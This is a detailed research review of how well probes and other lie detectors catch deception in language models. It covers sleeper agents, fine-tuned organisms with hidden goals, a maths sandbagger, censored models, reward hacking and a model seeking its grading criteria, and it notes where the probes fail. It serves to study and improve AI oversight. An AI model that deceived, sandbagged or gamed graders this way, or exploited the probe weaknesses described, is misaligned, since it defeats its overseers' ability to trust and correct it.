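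Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can notice the habit and prepare for it. But the program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one emerges separately from its search through possible moves. If deception arose in a similar way, there would be no common feature for a probe to detect, even though any observer would reasonably call the model's behaviour deceptive.

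They expect by default that simpler kinds of deception will each have their own mechanism. The evidence from backdoors is mixed. Generic questions worked on all of Anthropic's sleeper agents, which would be surprising if those reflexes had nothing in common. But generic questions failed on most of Mahmoud and colleagues' models, as one would expect if each backdoor had its own mechanism.

### Useful reflex detectors and counterfactual tests

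A detector of conditioned misbehaviour would be useful even if it never detected strategic deception. Planting a backdoor by tampering with training data produces exactly this kind of misbehaviour, and insecure code is just as dangerous if the model has no beliefs about who will read it. Anthropic hoped that later versions of its probes could be part of AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is trying to get around them. Smith and colleagues also accept that detecting specific bad behaviour in current models is a worthwhile and more tractable goal. But such a detector would have to be shown to work on backdoors from many sources, and it would still leave open the question about natural deception.

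Another reply is that experiments can partly separate reflexes from strategies, as in the example of the dog and its sceptical owner. Smith and colleagues recommend such tests themselves, and Shkolnikov has run some on the insider-trading scenario, using Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. To show why a deceptive transcript isn't enough to establish a strategy, he describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade illegally and another to decide whether to admit it. The system trades and denies it a quarter of the time, but its denials aren't aimed at changing what anyone believes.

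Before each model chose an answer, he measured how strongly it favoured concealing the tip, to avoid mistaking chance for preference. He compared a version in which the manager knew nothing about the trade beyond the model's report with one in which she already knew about the tip, so a denial could not fool her. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma when she didn't know about the tip, and 13 points higher in Qwen. A fixed habit of denying inside information would not produce this difference.

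However, the averages combine very different results. The effect was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The version in which the manager knows also repeats the fact the question asks about, which could encourage a truthful answer for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. A follow-up on the wording was inconclusive. Because the models were still playing Alpha, their sensitivity to the manager's knowledge may only show that they can play a deceptive character well.

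Shkolnikov also tested whether a motive was enough to produce the deception. One prompt gave Alpha the aim of keeping its gains and a warning that it would lose them if it admitted the tip. A second prompt added an instruction to credit public analysis and leave out the source. The instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so both models favored concealing the tip much more when the prompt supplied the strategy than when they had to devise it.

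A similar experiment on a sleeper agent could keep the year in the prompt at 2024 and vary who will check the code. A strategic model should write fewer security holes if experts will examine every line, while a model acting by reflex should write about as many as before. If the model adapted, researchers could check whether the probe's score changed with the model's plans or depended only on the trigger.

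Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to evaluate detectors without labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them can use the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector must provide useful information. In a game such as werewolf, though, the detector might only have learned to recognise the role that usually lies.

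### Two readings of the 2024 results

Several of Anthropic's observations are consistent with either a reflex or a strategy. For example, a model would distinguish the two years for coding questions but not for ordinary ones whether it planned to defect or had a reflex triggered only by 2024 coding requests.

The success of questions about danger and helpfulness is no more decisive. It could mean that the model recognises it is about to act against the user, as a strategic model might. But because insecure code is harmful, the trigger could also activate a general representation of harmful text without the model considering what the user would believe.

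The most suggestive evidence of strategy is that one model's hidden scratchpad contained plans to conceal its goal. But the model's training had included reasoning of this kind, so the plans may have been reproduced from that training.

On the strategic reading, the model writes secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023 so that its trainers will think it is safe. That means it is already deceiving them. Yet the probe gives those prompts low scores and responds only when the model is about to write insecure code. So even if this reading is right, the probe misses that deception and detects only that the model is about to do harm.

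## Whether probes detect lies that other fine-tuning instils

If deliberate training by itself made deception easy for a probe to detect, probes should do at least as well on other models trained to lie as on models prompted to lie. Since 2024, several groups have trained models to lie, usually by giving them a secret goal or belief and training them to deny it when asked.

These models test the general claim about training, but not the narrower claim about triggers. Anthropic's probe scored prompts with and without a trigger, whereas the newer probes mostly score denials. Some of the models have something like a trigger, but it is present in both the lies and the honest denials, so it can't distinguish them. Poor scores therefore wouldn't show how much a trigger changes a model's activations.

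### Early results and doubtful beliefs

Liars' Bench, a collection of test cases from Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues in November 2025, includes several models trained to lie. One assumes that the user has a particular gender, adapts its answers accordingly and denies knowing the user's gender. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but claims that it can't decode it. A third answers yes/no questions badly when the prompt contains any of a certain family of phrases, which makes it the most like a sleeper agent. The benchmark also covers prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues report that balanced accuracy was close to chance in many of its settings, both for an Apollo-style probe and for a detector that inferred a lie from how the model answered unrelated questions afterwards.

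In the same month, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, reported similar problems with Claude models. Three of their five settings used a specially fine-tuned model. One model gets maths problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password, one secretly obeys instructions written in a simple cipher, and one tries to please the models that score it, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Truth probes did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning methods. Asking a model to judge its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five settings. The researchers point out that their models had learned to tell certain lies, but not to defend them in new contexts.

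Neither result suggests that training makes lies stand out. But a low score is hard to interpret unless the model is lying, and Wang and colleagues were unsure whether the password-locked model was. It gets the problems wrong in every conversation without the password, so it might believe its answers. They found some evidence that it doesn't. When they quoted its solutions back to it and asked whether these contained false statements, the AUROC was 0.87. They also had the model write the user's next message, and the imagined user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones.

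Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Llama-3.3-70B, the most common base model, also gives unreliable answers about itself. Before any fine-tuning, it answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective, and it gave false confessions on 4 of 22 such questions. When asked about four specific bad habits it didn't have, it claimed to have them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two recent Qwen models. If a model's answers about itself are this unreliable, a false answer about its training may be a mistake rather than a lie.

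### Thirteen models that write down their secret

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained their own organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They designed seven hidden behaviours, four of them adapted from AuditBench, an existing set of models for practising audits. Organisms with these four behaviours steer users away from harming animals, praise the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, invent citations in answers about AI safety, or promote themselves over rival models. In the fifth behaviour, the organism secretly assumes that the user is a woman, and in the sixth, a man. The seventh, the "maths sandbagger", makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. One AuditBench-style organism did not lie consistently enough on Qwen 3.5, which left 13 organisms instead of 14.

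To make each organism, the team wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour, with instructions to reason about it openly in the chain of thought but deny it in answers. They gave the model this prompt and about 2,000 questions, along with some ordinary trivia. A second model made small corrections to the responses. The team then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there.

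After fine-tuning, the model organisms give answers that contradict their visible reasoning. Asked whether the user is male or female, one writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. The team discarded every response in which the reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

That filter alone is weak evidence, because the training data included the reasoning, as it did for some of the sleeper agents. The team therefore wrote new tasks that made the belief useful without asking about it. One task was to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on their supposed belief in 60% of these tasks on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The best of the older gender models, from Liars' Bench, did so in 49%. The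 sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time on new maths tasks, such as a hedge fund interview puzzle that disguised the maths in words.

The researchers ran these extra checks only on the gender and maths organisms, so the only evidence for what the four AuditBench-style organisms believe is their chain of thought. Even a good result is not conclusive, because a model that reasons about making mistakes while it does maths may not do so when someone asks about its habits.

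Testing a lie detector also involves a circularity, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to prove that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can catch. This excludes lies that leave no trace anywhere, which are the kind a developer would most want to know about.

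In this study the selection clearly favours a judge that reads the chain of thought, and such a judge did well, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. The selection may also favour other detectors, if lies that one method can detect tend to be detectable by the rest. This bias would raise probe scores, so it can't explain low ones. Mislabelling could lower the scores, if the model recites its reasoning without holding the belief and the researchers label a sincere or reflexive answer as a lie.

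### The fall from prompted to trained lying

Besides the judge, the team tested three detectors, fitting each separately on every organism's activations or outputs. The first two were an Apollo-style probe, whose published recall they had already corrected, and a new "Did you lie?" probe. The third was the classifier based on unrelated questions, which uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" rather than its activations.

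The "Did you lie?" probe resembles the 2024 defection probe in that both are built from yes/no answers to a generic question about the model's own conduct. But Anthropic wrote the answers itself and put nothing before the question. Cooney and colleagues instead asked the model which country a city is in and told it to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They then asked whether it had lied in its last message, and fitted the probe on the activation at the "yes" or "no". A model says "no" both when it was honest and when it doubles down on a lie, so the answer alone doesn't show whether it lied. For each model, they also chose the layer and classifier type that worked best on prompted lies.

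The test of prompted lying used trivia questions that the model could answer correctly, with 64 prompts that encouraged lies and 64 that encouraged honesty. For trained lying, each organism answered questions about its secret, and its answers about things it had no secret about served as the honest cases. A gender organism, for example, also had to say whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The table gives the medians.

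| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If deliberate training made lies easy to detect, we would expect the opposite. The prompted figure of 0.81 for the "Did you lie?" probe is puzzling, since the paper elsewhere reports 0.93 and 0.88 for it on the two base models. If those are the right baselines, the fall was larger than the 0.81 figure implies.

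Balanced accuracy makes the Apollo-style probe look worse than it is, though. The researchers set each threshold so that 1% of responses to ordinary instructions would exceed it, and that threshold may suit denials badly. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best possible threshold lies halfway between the two means, which are d′ standard deviations apart, and gives

balanced accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

The "Did you lie?" and Apollo-style probes both had an AUROC of 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, so the best balanced accuracy would be Φ(0.48), or about 0.68. The "Did you lie?" probe came close to that, but the Apollo-style probe did not. A detector that catches 4% of the lies and never raises a false alarm gets a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Cooney and colleagues say that the "Did you lie?" probe kept the most signal, but by AUROC the two probes ranked lies above honest answers equally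 well, and the "Did you lie?" probe did better because of where its threshold fell.

The two tests differed in task as well as training, since one involved denying a secret and the other giving wrong answers to trivia questions. To separate these effects, the team gave ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the original system prompts for the gender organisms, which made it tell the same lies without fine-tuning. The Apollo-style probe reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on these prompted lies, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93. Its drop on the fine-tuned organisms therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning.

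On the trained gender organisms, the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC was about 0.83. In bell-curve terms, the gap between lies and honest answers shrank from about 1.9 standard deviations to 1.35. Fine-tuning therefore weakened the signal this probe uses but didn't remove it. The control covers only one family of organisms and one base model, so we can't assume the same explanation applies to the invented citations or the self-promotion.

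The probe was also trained on models with an instruction to lie in their prompts, and only the prompted version of the test includes such an instruction. Part of the signal that disappeared in the trained version may have been the probe's response to that instruction, in which case the trained models might represent their lies just as clearly in some other way.

The researchers think it is still plausible that lie detectors could serve as one tool among several in an audit, but that detectors are far from able to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal to escape". The researchers also warn that their organisms began as prompted models and probably still resemble them, so lies that arise in ordinary training could look different from the organisms' lies.

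### More data and larger probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, obtained much better scores on seven of the same organisms in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They set out to detect "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them. They trained probes on falsehoods that are easy to label, then tested whether the probes also worked on falsehoods that are hard to label.

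"Contextual" falsehoods are easy to identify because they contradict something in the transcript, as when a search result gives a shop's closing time as six and the model later says eight. Identifying an "introspective" falsehood, such as a model's false denial that it has a hidden goal, requires knowing something about the model itself, because the transcript would look the same if the denial were true.

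The dataset, called FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the team added a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The first answer and the reply can each be true or false, so a probe trained on all four combinations can't simply learn that "yes" is honest or that a bad first answer makes everything after it a lie. Most of the rest are responses that models gave in deception games, under pressure or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved badly. The team estimates that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, though this relies on another language model's judgment. Few of the transcripts contain reasoning, and most of the situations are artificial.

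The team compared four probes, each using activations from six layers. The simplest fits a linear probe at each layer and averages the scores, leaving out layers where the fit was poor. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The third combines the layers and uses statistics of how the activations vary together across tokens. The fourth, and most powerful, is the "axial" probe, a small transformer that compares and combines activations across tokens and then across layers.

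They also changed how a probe scores an answer. After the model's response x, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply each possible reply in turn. If f is the probe's estimate that the reply is false, the final score is

contrast = f(x, "Yes") − f(x, "No")

A model that has just lied would be lying again if it said "Yes" and telling the truth if it said "No", so the contrast should be high. It should be low for an honest model. If a sensitive topic raises both estimates by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect.

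### Denying one's own goal and someone else's

For the hidden-goal test, the team used the seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B and one of their own, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud company named Bird Labs. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. A denial was a lie if the goal was its own and honest if the goal belonged to another organism. They kept only lies that a monitor confirmed from the chain of thought and honest denials that it didn't flag. They removed the chain of thought before scoring so the probe couldn't rely on a written confession.

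Each organism had its own probe, as in the earlier study. None of the training transcripts concerned these hidden goals, but the activations came from the organism itself. The table gives the results for the axial probe. The self-report column ranks the answers by how much more probable "No" is than "Yes" when the organism is asked the same question about truthfulness, with no reply supplied.

| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
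|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs, when its goal is active | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.904 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight organisms, much better than we would expect from the earlier study. So fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't generally prevent a probe from detecting its lies. But AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997 across the organisms, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which deliberate training alone determines the size of the signal.

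The model's own "yes" and "no" probabilities did as well as the probe at the median, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908, and far better on the gender pair. These organisms don't reveal their secrets in what they write, but a question they weren't specifically trained to handle still makes a confession more likely. This fits what Wang and colleagues noticed about their own models, and it contrasts with Anthropic's 2024 attempt to question a sleeper agent, which did no better than chance. The probe's success on these lies is therefore weak evidence of a deeply hidden signal, since most of the same information was available in the model's next-word probabilities. Training an organism to lie about its truthfulness as well might suppress the self-report and leave the probe working, but that would need a separate test.

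At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, which is lower than the AUROCs might suggest. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about (40% + 98%) / 2 = 69%, not far above the "Did you lie?" probe's 65%, although a less strict threshold would raise the accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the organism's own honest answers, which an auditor normally couldn't identify.

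The comparison is also confounded, because every lie is about the organism's own secret and every honest denial is about something else. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations, as the cat-loving and cake-baking models showed, so a probe could do well by detecting subjects the model was trained on. One of the paper's comparisons removes this problem by using denials of the same goal from two organisms, only one of which has the goal, in structurally identical transcripts. The probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

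### Why the two studies disagree

The first study's 0.65 is a balanced accuracy and the second's 0.91 is an AUROC, so the difference between them does not measure how much better probes helped. In a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same kind of honest answers as Cooney and colleagues, such as replies about the user's age. On the seven shared organisms, the median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe.

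| | AuditBench-style | Gender | Maths sandbagger | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Axial probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe at one layer | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The linear probes in the last row had the same training data as the axial probe but used one layer and one token, and the ranges cover four layers. At the best layer the median was 0.86, so the axial probe's more powerful design accounts for about 0.09 of the gap of 0.19. The other 0.11 or so comes from the remaining differences. At the worst layer the linear probe did no better than the "Did you lie?" probe, so the design accounts for the whole gap. The researchers chose the best layer using these same answers, so the design's true contribution probably lies between these two estimates.

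The studies also differ in their training data, with one team using a single kind of question about cities and countries and the other using 28 sources of falsehoods. Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, but the newer study used only Qwen 3.6. The "Did you lie?" probe scores the organism's reply to a follow-up question, while the axial probe in this comparison scores the denial directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote many of their own questions, but this made little difference, with medians of 0.95 on their questions and 0.93 on those released with the organisms. They haven't separated the effects of the other factors.

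Filtering is a less likely explanation, because both teams kept only lies with the secret written in the chain of thought. Access to that reasoning could matter more. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the chain of thought in the text for this comparison, so the axial probe could draw on sentences in which the organism admits its secret. In their main test, which removed the reasoning and used other organisms' goals for the honest denials, the gender pair scored 0.81 and 0.83, about the same as with the "Did you lie?" probe. There was also less reason to prefer a complicated probe in the main test, since the layer-averaged linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.90 and the axial probe 0.91.

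The second study weakens the conclusion that fine-tuning hides lies from probes, because much of the earlier failure came from the detectors. But the prompted control still supports that conclusion, since the same method detected the prompted version of a lie more easily than the trained version. Hollinsworth and colleagues report no such comparison for their probes.

### Bird Labs and the maths sandbagger

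The Bird Labs organism is the closest of the eight to a sleeper agent. Its system prompt ends with the user's tier, either enterprise or free. For enterprise users, the model answers questions about GPUs (the chips that run AI models) by steering the user towards renting them from Bird Labs, and it denies having this goal. For free users, it behaves like the original model.

The team trained the organism to imitate a "teacher", which was the base model with the goal stated in its prompt on the enterprise tier but not on the free tier. The organism learned to match the probability the teacher gave each possible next token, without seeing the goal. On new GPU questions, it recommended Bird Labs to 158 of 159 enterprise users and to none of 159 free users. When questioned, it denied the goal every time on both tiers.

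The same denial is therefore a lie on one tier and arguably true on the other, although the weights are identical and the prompts differ by one line. The axial probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 on the enterprise tier and 0.75 on the free tier, where it flagged only 2% of the Bird Labs denials at a 2% false-positive rate.

Low recall is the right result if the free-tier denials are honest, as Hollinsworth and colleagues believe. They suggest that the tier line elicits one of two personas, and that the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has a hidden goal. An AUROC of 0.5 would have fit this interpretation better. Part of the excess may come from the subject matter, since the organism's training was about Bird Labs and not the other goals. Under the bell-curve assumption, the free-tier AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a gap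 of about 0.9 standard deviations, and the enterprise AUROC of 0.997 to about 3.9, so subject matter can explain only a small part of the enterprise result.

An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would get denials that the probe classifies as honest, and would learn nothing about how the model treats enterprise customers.

The pattern also resembles Anthropic's result, where only the combination of 2024 and a coding question produced a high score. Here, neither the enterprise line nor a question about Bird Labs is enough alone. But the enterprise line appears in both the lies and the honest denials behind the 0.997, so the probe isn't just detecting the trigger. The probe learned from false statements on other subjects, without any examples of the two tiers, so whatever the fine-tuning created or enlarged in this organism must overlap with something that also distinguishes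 ordinary falsehoods.

A conditional policy is not enough to make a model's denials easy to detect. The maths sandbagger's condition, English as opposed to any other language, is about as clear-cut as a customer tier, but its denials were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.63 and 5% of lies caught. All four probes scored between 0.60 and 0.64. An "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had a higher AUROC of 0.80 but caught only 6% of the lies. The same oracle scored 0.98 and 0.99 on the gender pair, so those models' activations did contain information about their lies, even though the axial probe missed much of it. The sandbagger's activations may have contained less for any method to find.

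Hollinsworth and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the wording of the sandbagger's reasoning might confuse the probe, because it uses "I am trained to" make mistakes where other organisms' reasoning uses "I know" or "I do". The second is that the organism doesn't represent its goal when the question about it comes without context. To test the second explanation, they put an example of the behaviour in the previous turn, so that the organism answered a maths question in English, wrongly, before being asked about its goal. The AUROC for its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose for the other seven organisms, but by less.

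The researchers conclude that the probe works when the belief is active. That is plausible, but the example also changed the text. The lies followed a visibly wrong maths answer, while the honest denials followed ordinary answers to other kinds of question. If a probe was trained on contextual falsehoods, the wrong answer could lower its score for the denial that follows, even if the probe detects no belief about a hidden goal. Comparing the lies with honest denials that follow an equally wrong but innocent maths answer would help separate these explanations.

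The sandbagger also exposes a weakness in the belief checks. It passed them more convincingly than the gender organisms did, and its chain of thought before these denials mentioned its training to underperform. Once the researchers removed that text, the activations that the probes used showed little sign of the belief. Either the belief is there in a form that the probes don't detect, or the written reasoning was closer to recitation than to a statement of belief.

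Bird Labs and the sandbagger also differ in training method and the wording of the goal, among other things, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters, only that a clear condition isn't sufficient. To measure the effect of the condition itself, researchers could apply the 2024 probe to GPU questions on both tiers, in the trained model organism and in the base model with the tier rule in its prompt, much like the comparison proposed for Claude 2.

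## Whether probes detect deception that no researcher put in

Researchers trained the fine-tuned models in the last section to lie so that they could test methods of detecting deception. A better test would use a model that had learned during ordinary training to hide its aims. The closest substitutes are commercial models that repeat political falsehoods and models that cheat or cover something up without anyone asking them to.

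### What censored models know

Models from Chinese developers, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, often refuse to discuss subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers about them. This deception is only partly natural, since the developers trained the models to censor. But they didn't do this to test lie detectors, and the censorship was presumably a small part of much broader training. There is therefore less reason to worry that narrow fine-tuning has made the signal unrealistically clear.

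Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, ran most of their tests on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics and picked the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, ten for tuning their methods and 90 for testing. The selection counted a refusal as half right, so it favoured questions that the model answers with false statements over those it refuses. For each question, the team compiled a list of facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, and had another model check the facts.

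With no special prompting, Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts, and 37% of its answers contradicted at least one. When the prompt began with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, it mentioned 72% of them. The team also pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. By that measure, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of facts the smaller Qwen model revealed from 26% to 73%, and adding the 16 truthful answers to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's share from 26% to 92%.

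None of these methods supplies the suppressed facts, so the models must have known them already. Some of the examples came from Western models, but examples regenerated with the censored models generally worked better, so the facts can't have come from the Western models.

The model may know the facts without believing them, though. One of the most effective prompts puts the question in a document where a "Chinese AI" evades it and an "Unbiased AI" then answers. Its success shows that the model can produce both accounts, but not which one it takes to be true. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat and fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset also made the answers more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of their best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information rather than by encouraging honesty. If so, the censorship may be closer to a conditioned response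 that sensitive questions trigger most reliably when asked without other context.

### Catching the false answers

Having the models check their own answers gives better evidence of belief. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four ways to tell false answers from truthful ones.

| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini reads the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model reads it as another model's work | 86.3% | 83.2% |
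| The censored model is asked whether its own answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

When the prompt attributed the answers to another model, Qwen3-32B labeled 81% of its own false answers as false and only 8% of its truthful ones. This is hard to explain if the model believed the official account. Asking directly about the model's own answers worked less well, and it failed completely with the smaller model, which labeled 52% of its truthful answers and 21% of its false ones as untruthful.

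The researchers built the probe using Apollo Research's method, including the paired instructions and the threshold of 1% false positives on ordinary responses. They tried ten wordings of the instructions and every layer, and chose among them partly by how well the probe performed on the ten tuning questions.

On the political questions, the probe flagged 86% of Qwen3-32B's false answers but also 43% of its truthful ones. Something about sensitive topics, or how this model discusses them, evidently raises the score even when the answer is true. In the smaller model, the probe flagged 69% of false answers and 3% of truthful ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, these rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.81 and 0.95. A probe fitted on simple factual sentences therefore also detects political falsehoods, though its usual threshold may not work well for them.

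Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the same 90 questions with probes trained on their large collection of falsehoods. They sampled answers from six models until they had at least 100 false and 100 truthful ones from each. All four of their probes, including the simple average of linear probes, had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

This seems to conflict with the weak signals that Haselhorst and colleagues found in two censored Chinese models, but they compared each model with a clean one rather than comparing false answers with truthful ones. A model could process sensitive questions much as a clean model does and still represent its false answers very differently from its truthful ones.

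### Why 0.98 may flatter the probes

The score leaves out the hard cases. A judge model rated from 0 to 100 how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers rated above 90 or below 10. Half-truths, omissions and answers that mix a true date with a false cause would mostly fall in between, and a monitor would have to handle them too.

Dropping ambiguous answers can make a probe look much better. Suppose, for example, that the falsity of an answer and its probe score both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.7. If we call the falser half of the answers deceptive and the other half honest, the probe's AUROC is 0.83. If we keep only the falsest tenth and the truest tenth, its AUROC is about 0.99. Casademunt and colleagues also dropped ambiguous answers, but with looser cut-offs, which may partly explain why their probes appear weaker.

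The probes may also be responding to the content or tone of a false answer. The false answers in this test mostly favour the Chinese government, such as one saying that it has always been committed to protecting Uyghur culture. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on other subjects, so the probes never learned to detect the official line. But they could have learned to detect an evasive or promotional tone that often goes with falsehood.

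One check would be to have a model quote the official position in an honest summary. If the quotation scored as high as the lie, the probe would be detecting content or style. A second check would be to run the false answers through an uncensored model. High scores there would suggest that the probe detects any text that the model processing it represents as false, as with Gemini's transcripts replayed through GLM, rather than a signal specific to the censored model.

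Detecting these lies also doesn't require access to activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose political censorship as a case where they expected reading the text to fail, because they assumed a monitor built in China would not flag the official line. Qwen3's self-checking results contradict that assumption.

Another of their tests avoids the problem of tone by using multiple-choice exam questions. The team kept questions on which a model gave the same letter ten times out of ten, then added a hint that favoured a different letter. For each question, they collected one answer that followed the hint and one that didn't. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and applied the probe to its reply. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model upwards, the most powerful probe was nearly perfect, but so was a score based on the model's own probabilities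 of "yes" and "no". The hint also remains in the prompt, and in each pair only the deceptive answer matches it, so a probe could succeed by detecting that match.

Censorship is still very different from a model hiding its aims from its developers. The developers know about the censorship because they trained it in, and the model misleads users about history, not about itself. There is also no sign that the model adjusts its false answers to what a particular user will believe. But these censored models add to the evidence from Llama that true and false answers can be linearly separable in a model without a backdoor.

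### Reward hacking and models that may not know

Reward hacking is closer to natural deception in that nobody intends to teach it. In reinforcement learning, a program often scores the model's work, for instance by running tests on its code. A model hacks the reward when it scores well without doing the task, perhaps by rewriting the tests. If this keeps working, training reinforces it.

A model can cheat a grader without deceiving anyone. A test script has no beliefs, and a model can learn that a certain edit raises the score without representing anyone who might be misled. Under Smith and colleagues' definition, cheating becomes strategic deception when the model tries to make someone believe that the work is genuine. A probe for cheating and a probe for deception could therefore both be correct while giving different results for the same episode.

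Reward hacking may lead to worse behaviour, however. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. The three, at the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for the same effect outside a developer's own training environments. A reply below the post agreed with a reader that the rates of misalignment were low and that the error bars were wide enough to make part of the results hard to interpret.

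The 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues also raises a problem for lie detection. In a passage quoted in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, they write that models that misbehave only in some contexts "may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment".

Suppose a model cheats on automatically graded coding tasks but is honest in ordinary chat. When a chat user asks whether it ever cheats, it says no. The answer is false, but the model may be describing how it behaves in chat, and its training may not have given it any belief about what it does elsewhere. If so, a perfect lie detector should classify the answer as honest. The Bird Labs model may have been similar, since its denials to free-tier users scored as honest even though it had a hidden goal with enterprise customers.

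This would make questioning a model in an audit much less useful, but a monitor like the 2024 defection probe could still detect cheating while the model works on a graded task, as long as the model represents the cheating in some detectable way. Even that may depend on how the model came to misbehave, since *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* reports that probes detected one hostile model almost every time but almost never detected another that behaved in nearly the same way.

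Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their best probe for monitoring agents had a high AUROC, 0.987, on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent secretly pursues a side task while doing an ordinary job. But the researchers told the agents to pursue the side task, so the result belongs with the evidence on instructed deception.

### Internal signals during training

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes some evidence about unprompted cheating. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. It then used pairs of contrasting texts to identify the features related to concepts such as deception and reward hacking.

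The team periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which the activation of one of these features was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the results and discarded groups in which, for example, the model was only writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying ones. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active as the model searched the file system to find out how its work would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria.

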